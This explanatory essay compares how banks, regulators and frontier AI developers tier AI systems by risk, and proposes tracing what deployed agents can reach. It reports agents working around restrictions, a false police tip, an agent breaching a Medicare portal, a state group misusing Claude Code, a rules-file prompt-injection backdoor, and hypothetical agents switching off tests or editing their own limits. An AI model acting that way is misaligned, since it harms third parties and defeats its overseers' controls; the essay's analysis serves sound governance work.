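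A bank can avoid this mistake under SR 26-2. Portfolio size is only an example of how to measure exposure, and the definition also covers models with a larger "business impact". A careful bank could use the agent's payment limits instead. But a bank with an established tiering system may apply it to agents unchanged, because its records already include portfolio size and usually don't include a list of everything an agent can access.

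Even the payment limits would not account for some kinds of harm. If the agent could also freeze accounts, it might wrongly freeze 40,000 customers' accounts over a weekend. Compensation of $50 each would cost the bank $2 million, much less than the fraudulent payments would. Meanwhile, some customers would be unable to buy food or medicine.

### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 in a footnote that calls them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, but it does apply to other AI models. A bank should use its own risk management practices to choose controls for anything outside the guidance's scope. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article,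 objects that this leaves bankers to work out agentic AI by themselves.

Two other limits apply even to the models SR 26-2 covers. First, regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models or does more than traditional community banking. That exception matters because a bank with $5 billion in assets could hold the accounts behind a payment app with millions of users. Second, the guidance is unenforceable. Examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

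When the guidance came out, the OCC announced that the three regulators would soon issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such requests ask the industry and the public for evidence, often before regulators write rules. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and there was no sign of it by early December.

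Other authorities have begun to fill the gap. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the umbrella group for state bank regulators had published questions and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, including many below the $30 billion threshold. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), published the same month, contrasted federal regulators' exclusion of agentic AI with state attorneys general's desire for Congress to take the opposite approach.

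On 4 November, the OCC then published a framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It comes much closer to worst-case classification than SR 26-2. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, by how much agency it has transferred to the system, and by the degree of human oversight, instead of by technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. SR 26-2 would probably exclude that simple agent both because it is agentic and because it is rules-based software.

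*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives a more detailed list of factors a bank could consider, including the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effects on customers, and the scope of the agent's permissions. Checking the scope of permissions would have revealed the problem with the payment agent. The OCC also suggests that monitoring should cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance.

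Some of the factors are less suitable for a worst-case tier. Human oversight may make a harmful payment less likely, but the loss is the same if the reviewer approves it by mistake. A fully explainable agent can still empty an account. A bank that averaged all the factors could give a dangerous agent a moderate rating because it was easy to explain and handled no sensitive data, which is a problem for scoring formulas in general.

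The framework is no more binding than SR 26-2. Morrison Foerster emphasise that it creates no expectations for banks, and most of its suggestions use words like "may" and "could". But it gives examiners a reason to ask what an agent could do if it failed, and a bank that had recorded only the size of a portfolio would have trouble answering.

### Model tiers in Britain and Canada

CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, expects banks covered by its statement SS1/23 to sort their models into tiers by materiality and complexity. The statement took effect in May 2024. Its suggested measures of materiality include the number of customers a model affects as well as the money involved. Counting customers is a small but useful addition, because a model that affects a million current accounts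 with low balances would seem minor if the bank considered only the money involved. The qualitative factors in materiality still refer to the bank's own solvency and financial performance.

Canada's guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, applies to banks, insurers and other federally regulated institutions, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI. Institutions must give each model a risk rating. The suggested factors include the size of the portfolio, as in the United States, but also the model's autonomy and its effects on customers. A Canadian bank would therefore have reason to rate the payment agent higher than its $20 million of invoices alone would justify.

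Unlike SR 26-2, neither document excludes generative and agentic AI. But both leave each institution to set its own tier boundaries, so two banks could still put the same agent in different tiers.

### Who should set the tiers

There are good reasons to let each organisation set its own tiers. SR 26-2 points out that similar models can present different risks at different banks, and this is even more true of agents, whose permissions vary with each deployment. A bank's engineers can find out whether its payment agent has a daily limit, but a regulator writing rules for thousands of banks can't. Rules also age quickly, which is why the OCC calls its framework a living document and plans to update it regularly. Banks also have an incentive to set the tiers carefully, since CRA expects those with defensible tiers and good measurements of exposure to deploy AI faster and more safely than those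 that treat the task as paperwork.

An organisation might give its own systems low tiers to save money. SR 26-2 includes a partial safeguard, "effective challenge", in which experts review a model critically. They need enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get things changed. Their review should catch a manager who understates a model's exposure. It won't help if the bank's measure of exposure is too narrow, because the experts would only be checking that it was calculated correctly.

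The measure is often too narrow to capture harm to outsiders. NIST's framework counts harm to people, communities and the environment as well as to the organisation, but SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". The 2011 guidance did not limit the consequences to financial ones, and it listed damage to a bank's reputation as one possible result.

Bank supervision has moved in the same direction. The Financial Services Forum's *Comment Letter on OCC Heightened Standards Proposal* (2026), from a trade group for large banks, quotes a 2025 proposal to concentrate on practices likely to "materially harm an institution's financial condition" and a proposal to stop examining banks for reputation risk. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners to material financial risks, as Sanneh reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower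 bank supervision procedures* (2026). This focus is defensible for agencies whose main concern is keeping banks solvent, but it makes examiners less likely to question a tier based only on harm to the bank.

The coding agent could cause much larger losses for customers than for the company. Suppose a faulty update shuts down all 4,000 megawatts for ten hours, leaving homes and businesses without 40,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. If the company sells power at $60 per megawatt-hour, it loses $2.4 million in sales. If each missing megawatt-hour costs customers $10,000 in spoiled goods, lost work and other damage, they lose $400 million, about 167 times as much. If the company ranked systems only by its own losses, it might put the agent in the same tier as a system whose worst failure is a billing error.

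Lawsuits, fines and compensation make organisations pay for some of the harm they do to others. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI increased by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard insurance policies left significant gaps. A company that expects to pay for a blackout will include at least part of the $400 million in its own estimate. But people often don't sue over small losses, and someone wrongly refused a loan by a model may never find out why. The amount a company expects to pay also depends on its chance of losing in court, so using that amount to set a tier would bring probability back into the classification.

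A regulator could leave the assessment to the organisation and still specify whose losses it has to count. M-25-21 does something like this for federal agencies. The agency decides whether a system is high-impact, but most of the effects it must consider are on the public. A similar rule would require the electricity company to count its customers' $400 million when classifying the agent, without the regulator needing to know how the agent works.

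## AI developers' tiers and frontier AI laws

Banks and federal agencies classify the AI systems they use, while developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models, classify the models themselves, often before any customer has decided where to deploy them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies. The policies share the idea of a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards.

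Since a developer can't list every future use of a model, it can instead start from a disaster, work out which capability a model would need to help cause it, and test for that capability. The trigger is then a capability, but the developer chose it because of the harm.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds:

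- The model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- The model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
- People rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
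- The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

The threshold for new weapons is based on a scenario in which a group has money and trained scientists but can't recruit one of the few hundred people able to design the weapon. An AI system's ability to stand in for that person therefore matters much more than its general scores in biology.

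The sabotage threshold depends on both what a system can do and how people use it. The same model could meet it in an AI company, where it helps train its successor, but not as a retailer's chatbot. Applying the threshold is therefore close to classifying a deployment, but the harm has to be global, so the electricity company's coding agent could black out a region without meeting it.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if a model reached a threshold and the required safeguards couldn't be put in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It still commits to delaying its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or strong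 evidence that every relevant competitor can show that catastrophic risk is contained.

Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development. This is a serious argument about the world's total risk, but a tier is meant to fix all the controls in advance, and under this approach a threshold no longer does that.

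For the weapons thresholds, Anthropic plans to maintain filters that block dangerous requests, test them against attempts to evade them, and protect the model from theft. For automated research, it plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for security threats, and have outsiders review its risk reports.

It can also be hard to tell when a company has reached a threshold, such as the one for automated research. Anthropic defines a doubling of the pace of progress as two years' normal progress in one year. If a year's normal progress equalled a ninefold increase in computing power, a doubling would mean an 81-fold increase in a year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July already met the threshold, although METR agreed that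 the catastrophic risk from them was low.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's unpublished figures, just short of 2. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold by itself. The next day it told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

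### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The $400 million blackout falls far below that threshold.

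OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds for each category. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while it is still developing the model. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that the company might change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system.

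OpenAI first used the Critical tier in 2026. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company couldn't rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, met this definition. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Its *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company later released a public version, GPT-6 Astra. A Critical rating therefore raises the required safeguards but doesn't rule out release.

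Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1, uses "critical capability levels". *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks* summarizes these as levels at which a model without safeguards could enable severe harm. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, faster AI research, and models that act against their developers' intentions. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, according to an update to its announcement of version 3 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Before releasing a model that has reached a relevant critical level, the company reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level.

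| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Trigger | Capability, and in one case access and reliance | High or Critical capability | Critical capability level, with earlier tracked levels |
| Harms | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, runaway AI research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misaligned models |
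| What changes | Planned safeguards, risk analysis, some outside review | Safeguards before deployment, and during development if Critical | Safeguards and a safety case review |

All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement and its limited accountability to outsiders. METR's access to Anthropic's unpublished data partly remedies this, because it allowed an outside group to disagree with the company about a specific threshold.

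### Public, restricted and internal access

Developers also limit who can use a model. With a public release, anyone can use it, subject to the usual filters and terms. With a restricted release, the developer gives it only to users it has vetted, sometimes with fewer filters so that, for example, a security team can test its own defences. With internal use, the developer keeps the model within the company.

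In September 2026, Google restricted the release of its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding it from the public for the time being. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a trusted-access scheme called Fairwind. Anthropic likewise lets some trusted users bypass its filters for dangerous requests.

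Some of the strongest models are available only inside the companies that developed them. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2", which was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on 24 November that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. It said the companies had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest ones could be released safely. Six days later, Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

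Withholding a model protects the public from users who would misuse it, but it has less effect on harm that the model causes by itself. An internal coding agent can delete the wrong files even if no one misuses it. Anthropic acknowledged in its response to Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

### Requirements for internal use

The frameworks cover internal use differently from public release. Anthropic publishes a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Staff can therefore use the model before outsiders see any analysis. An internal model's ability to help make weapons doesn't trigger this requirement.

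OpenAI similarly distinguishes between internal and external deployment. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, High biological capability requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, while High cyber capability probably also requires safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use. The distinction makes sense when the danger comes from outside users seeking instructions for making a weapon, but less so for cyberattacks, because an internal agent may have better tools and wider access than any customer.

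Google DeepMind has extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its critical levels for AI research. All three developers therefore recognise that internal use can be dangerous, though they concentrate on a few kinds of danger. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic even considers external use an unlikely source of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model, compared with internal use. On that view, a scheme that automatically ranked internal systems lower would put the more likely source of such a catastrophe in the lower tier.

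OpenAI changed its practice after an incident in which its AI exploited systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it hadn't monitored all internal training and testing in which models used tools. It now monitors all such training and testing for models above a certain capability level, and every use of Astra with tools. Staff are expected to stop an activity that triggers a top-priority alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. It also paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

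By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. This is better than a single pre-release check because a model can do harm at any of these stages.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving their successors. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it internally for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the delay could grow.

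Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this inadequate because the waiting periods would add only 84 days in total if rapid self-improvement took six more generations of models. The rule is still unusual because it restricts what a company may do with a model that no customer can use.

### What happened in internal use in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested the assumption that internal systems are low-risk. In October, Anthropic disclosed cases in which its Claude models had acted on real websites. In most of them, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

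In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) that the tip was marked as spam. It seems to have done little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If officers had believed a false tip like this one, they could have gone after an innocent person.

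The important fact about Haiku was that someone had connected it to the live internet during a test. Haiku is the smallest model in Anthropic's range, and this version had been on public sale since 2025, so neither its capability nor its release status would have put it in a high tier.

OpenAI had a more serious case in June, when one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

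In these incidents, systems that no outsider was using affected a police force and a national health scheme on another continent. None of the reported effects came close to a catastrophe, but anyone classifying the systems by the worst harm they can cause would still have to consider what else the agents could have done with the same access, such as altering or publishing patients' records.

An organisation that learns about a breach after three months can't warn patients or change passwords in time to prevent misuse of the data. A company that takes months to notice harm from its internal systems also has less reason to be confident that they have caused none.

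The companies responded by treating internal work as riskier. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that emerged in late July. SC Media reported that in August Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low".

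### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The developers' frameworks were voluntary when they first appeared, but some US states now require them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It combines three tests:

- **Computation.** A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk.
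- **Revenue.** The strictest duties apply to a developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.
- **Effect.** A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The first two tests determine which developers are covered, and the third determines which harms they must manage. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and regularly send the state a summary of their internal-use assessments. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties but must still publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents.

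To count as a catastrophe under SB 53, an incident must do more than meet the numerical thresholds. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded its developer's or user's control; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it. A blackout that killed 60 people therefore wouldn't qualify if it resulted from a faulty update by a coding agent that was following instructions.

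SB 53's severity threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, which is thousands of deaths. Anthropic avoids this mismatch by giving "catastrophic risk" its plain meaning in its own policy and addressing the statutory definition in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate governance framework in May that explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU code of practice.

The law would probably not have shortened the delays in the 2026 incidents. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most kinds of incident count only if someone has died or been injured, or if a catastrophic risk has materialised. The false police tip and the Medicare breach appear to meet neither condition. A lower threshold for reporting than for classification would help, because minor incidents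 often show what a system can affect before it causes serious harm.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53. The version legislators passed in 2025 determined which developers were covered by their spending on computation, and it defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to SB 53, including by adopting the $500 million revenue test. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less than in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

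### Federal proposals

Federal rules for frontier models are mostly voluntary so far. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes a June executive order telling agencies to develop a classified benchmark for designating "covered frontier models". Developers can let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well or badly on it, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

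By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main difference | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Not law |
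| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |

All three depend mainly on how advanced or dangerous the model is. Approval before release would do little about a model a company never releases. The SAFE AI Act would go further, because evaluators inside the company could see internal systems and the liability rule depends on what a model did to others. Under that rule, a company might have to pay for a breach like the Medicare one even if it had never offered the agent to customers. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and liability applies only after the harm.

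### Regulating the company

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the largest AI developers as companies rather than regulating individual models. The rules could apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development. A regulator would then examine each company's security, internal use of AI and risk management as a whole, much as a bank supervisor examines a bank.

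Company-level rules avoid some of the problems with computation thresholds. A developer can make a model much more capable after its main training, or by letting it reason for longer, without much change to the computation figure that decides its legal status. Company-level rules also apply before release, when the internal incidents occurred, and they spare small firms from proving that their products aren't frontier models.

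Anthropic's automated research threshold also supports the argument for company-level regulation. The company met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, although it didn't think its newest released model met it. A regulator that looked at one model at a time could have missed this. SB 53 already regulates partly at the company level through its revenue test, but a developer must also have trained a model above the computation threshold.

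The main objection is that a small company's deployment can do as much harm as a large one's. Suppose the electricity company replaced its in-house team with a 12-person contractor that used an openly available model to write and release the same control software. If the contractor earned $3 million a year and never trained a model of its own, neither SB 53 nor a rule based on research spending would cover it, but a faulty update could still shut down all 4,000 megawatts.

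Ball and Ramakrishnan could fairly reply that their proposal concerns the risks of frontier development, and that electricity regulators can set rules for power plants. Under a company-level rule, those regulators would start from better-tested models. But they wouldn't learn from it which of their thousands of contractors had connected a model to a release server.

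## Tracing what a deployed agent can reach

The 12-person contractor could black out a region because it had connected a model to a release server. To discover a connection like this, a classifier has to examine the deployment itself, in four steps:

1. Decide which components to classify together.
2. List everything they can use and everyone who acts on their output.
3. Follow each item on the list to the systems and people it affects.
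4. Repeat the exercise assuming an ordinary error, misuse by a user, takeover by an outsider, and a system pursuing a goal nobody intended.

This produces a list of what the deployment could affect, which the classifier needs before grading any harm.

### Deciding what to classify together

A single agent is often too small a unit to analyze. Suppose the electricity company replaces its coding agent with two agents. One writes control software and saves it to a shared folder, and the other reviews the software and labels it approved. Every night, a script with no AI in it sends all approved software to the power plants.

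Assessing the writing and reviewing agents separately could put both in a low tier, the first because it can't approve its own work and the second because it can't write software. Each assessment relies on the other agent as the safeguard, but together they can do everything the original agent could. If they run on the same model, they may also share blind spots.

Liu and colleagues give a multi-agent system the highest tier of any agent in it. This stops a company from hiding one dangerous agent among several harmless ones, but it doesn't help when two low-tier agents are dangerous together, because the system still gets a low tier. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for managing AI agents in banks, describes a similar gap in testing. Agents that each pass their own test can still go wrong in combination, because no test covered how they behave together. Agents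 that contribute to the same result therefore need to be traced together, much as linked agents are assessed together under the EU's draft guidelines.

Agents that share a credential also belong in one unit. A credential is a password, key or token that software uses to prove its identity to another system. Suppose the electricity company has another agent that answers questions about maintenance schedules, and an administrator let it use the coding agent's account. The release server treats both agents as the same user. If the scheduling agent can send requests to that server, it can release software to power plants, although nobody gave it a tool for doing so.

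Grouping agents by credential can produce an awkwardly large unit, for example if 40 agents share one account. The company can fix this by giving each agent its own account with only the permissions it needs.

The underlying model is usually too broad a unit to classify, because the same model might draft a staff newsletter in one deployment and control power plants in another. But it is the right unit for finding failures that could affect many deployments at once, just as an error in one house price index could affect all ten bank models that use it.

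### Listing what the agent can use

The list should cover six kinds of item. For the original coding agent, it might look like this:

| Item | What to record | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Each possible action, and whether anyone can undo it | Edit code, run tests, release updates |
| Credentials | Everything the account permits | Release rights for every plant, including two that engineers update by hand |
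| Data | What the agent can read, and who can write to it | Code, fault reports, suppliers' manuals |
| Spending limits | The limit per action and in total | $500 of computing a day |
| Network access | Which addresses the agent can contact | Company network and public code libraries |
| People | Who acts on the output, and what they can do | Engineers and control room staff |

The credentials row shows why a list of tools isn't enough. The company intended the agent to update only some of the plants, but its account works for all of them.

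The list should contain what the agent can do, even if it has never done it. An agent chooses its tools while running, so last month's logs don't show which ones it will use next month. Narayanan and Nagaraj likewise count the tools registered for an agent, regardless of how often it uses them. They sort tools into four classes, which they also use in a scoring formula: reading internal data, reading external data, making reversible changes, and making irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer.

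Tools that only read data still need attention, because they can expose an agent to an outsider's instructions. If the coding agent reads suppliers' manuals, anyone who can edit those manuals can add text for it to read.

An agent's spending needs a total limit as well as a limit per action, because the agent can repeat an action many times, as the bank's payment agent did.

People are the easiest item on the list to forget. The CV tool can't send an email or change a record, so its list would be almost empty without the office manager, who uses its ranking to decide whom to interview.

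### Following the connections downstream

The next step is to treat the deployment as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows called edges. Each node is a system or person, and each edge points from one node to another that it can change or that relies on its output. The classifier starts at the agent, marks every node its edges point to, and repeats this from each newly marked node until there are no new nodes to mark. The marked nodes are the affected set.

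For the coding agent, the arrows lead to the release server, then to the plants' control systems, the grid, and the homes, hospitals and water pumps that the grid supplies. A hospital is in the affected set even if its generators would keep it running. The set is therefore an outer limit on where harm could spread, and many of its members might not be harmed. The classifier can stop following a branch when no one can describe a credible way for harm to travel further along it.

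Narayanan and Nagaraj demonstrated the method with a simulation of 17 invented bank agents and 15 dependencies between them. They made the agent in charge of executing trades fail its test, while the other 16 passed. Their software then blocked every agent that depended on the failed one, either directly or through other agents:

| Blocked agent | Takes input from |
|---|---|
| Position limit monitor | Trade execution agent |
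| Counterparty exposure calculator | Trade execution agent |
| Limit-breach alerts | Position limit monitor, portfolio risk agent |
| Internal data retriever | Position limit monitor |
| Reference data lookup | Counterparty exposure calculator |
| Report formatter | Limit-breach alerts, document classifier |

The failure blocked these six agents and left the other ten operating. The agent that sends limit-breach alerts shows why the classifier has to follow whole paths. One of its two sources, the portfolio risk agent, was working normally, but the other depended on the failed agent.

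The simulation is a clear illustration, but it isn't evidence about how failures spread in real banks. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that the blocking rule makes the affected set equal to everything downstream, so the software could hardly have produced another result. They used synthetic data and didn't run any language models.

The graph's main limitation is that it contains only the dependencies declared in each agent's configuration file. Suppose the counterparty exposure calculator also saved its results in a shared table, and the agent that values collateral read that table through an undeclared dependency. The valuation agent would receive bad data, and so would an audit log reader that depends on it. The failure would then affect eight agents, but the graph would still show six. The system flags declared dependencies on anything unregistered, but it can't flag undeclared ones.

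The number of agents in the affected set is also a poor measure of harm. If the credit decision agent had failed, the same rule would have blocked only four agents. But wrong credit decisions would also affect people applying for loans, who aren't in the graph because its nodes are all agents.

When one agent uses another as a tool, Narayanan and Nagaraj draw an arrow from the tool to the agent that called it, since the caller relies on the answer. A trace of possible harm also needs an arrow from the caller to the tool, because a payment agent, for example, can do harm through the payment system it calls.

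Agents often work in loops, for example when one agent sends work back to another for correction. Narayanan and Nagaraj's method requires a graph without loops, so they treat each round as a separate node and cap the number of rounds. Someone classifying a system who only needs to know which nodes are affected can skip this step and mark each node only once.

### Repeating the trace under four assumptions

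The connections that matter depend on what goes wrong, so the classifier follows them again under each of the four assumptions.

| Assumption | CV tool | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Ranks good applicants last | Releases a faulty update |
| Misuse by a user | The manager has it screen out older applicants | An angry engineer has it disable safety checks |
| Takeover by an outsider | An applicant hides instructions in a CV to come first | An attacker shuts down every plant at once |
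| Unintended goal | Little beyond a distorted ranking | Switches off the tests that keep rejecting its updates |

An ordinary error happens while the agent is doing its normal job, so the harm usually begins in the systems it normally uses. The coding agent might send a faulty update to the plants it is supposed to maintain, but it is unlikely to update the other two by accident.

An agent can be misused against targets unrelated to its work. Liu and colleagues describe a case, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the company's coding agent, Claude Code, into spying on roughly 30 targets. The agent carried out about 80–90% of the operation by itself. The classifier also has to record network access, because a list of the systems an agent needs for its job wouldn't include victims chosen by its user.

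An outsider who takes over an agent can use all its permissions, in any order, together with anything stolen elsewhere. Liu and colleagues describe an attack called the Rules File Backdoor, which the security company Pillar Security disclosed in March 2025. Attackers could put invisible characters in the configuration files of the coding assistants Copilot and Cursor to manipulate the code that the assistants produced. The classifier would therefore need to know who can edit the coding agent's configuration files as well as what the agent can release.

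The assumption of an unintended goal covers an agent that works around a restriction, as Anthropic's models did on real websites, as well as a model with a secret long-term plan. An agent working around a restriction might use a password it finds in an old file, or split a forbidden action into smaller ones that each look routine. It might also make the problem harder to notice, which gives the harm more time to spread.

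For an agent with broad permissions, assuming that an outsider takes it over often gives nearly the same affected set as assuming that it pursues an unintended goal, because in both cases the agent may use anything available to it. The classifier can then do one trace for both and add whatever an outsider could bring. Neither assumption adds much for the CV tool, which can act only through its ranking.

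### Which limits shorten the reach

A limit reduces what an agent can reach only if something outside the model enforces it. If the release server rejects every update from the coding agent to a particular plant, the classifier can remove the arrow to that plant. An instruction not to update the plant isn't enough to remove the arrow. The agent may misread the instruction, a user or an outsider may persuade the agent to ignore it, or the agent may ignore it to finish its task.

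Instructions and safety training are worth having because they can make a harmful action much less likely, but they don't lower a system's worst-case tier, which leaves out likelihood. The same applies to a filter that blocks most dangerous requests, even if it runs outside the model. If one request in a thousand gets through, that request does as much harm as it would have without the filter.

The agent also mustn't be able to change the limit. A daily cap on the bank's payment agent would be a real limit if the payment system enforced it, but not if the agent could edit the file that contains the cap.

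Human approval is harder to classify. Narayanan and Nagaraj distinguish five levels of oversight:

- **Approval of every action.** Nothing happens until someone agrees, so this can prevent a harmful action.
- **A chance to intervene.** The action goes ahead after a set time unless someone objects, so it also goes ahead if the reviewer is at lunch.
- **Daily review of logs.** This can shorten a problem but can't prevent it. The payment agent could empty an account before anyone opened the log.
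- **Review of exceptions.** People see only unusual cases, which is little help if the agent decides what counts as unusual.
- **No review of individual actions.** This doesn't limit the agent at all.

Even approval of every action counts as a safeguard only if the system enforces it. The release server should require the engineer's credential, which the agent can't use. The engineer also needs enough time and information to refuse. Someone who approves 200 updates a day from summaries written by the agent mostly checks the agent's account of its own work.

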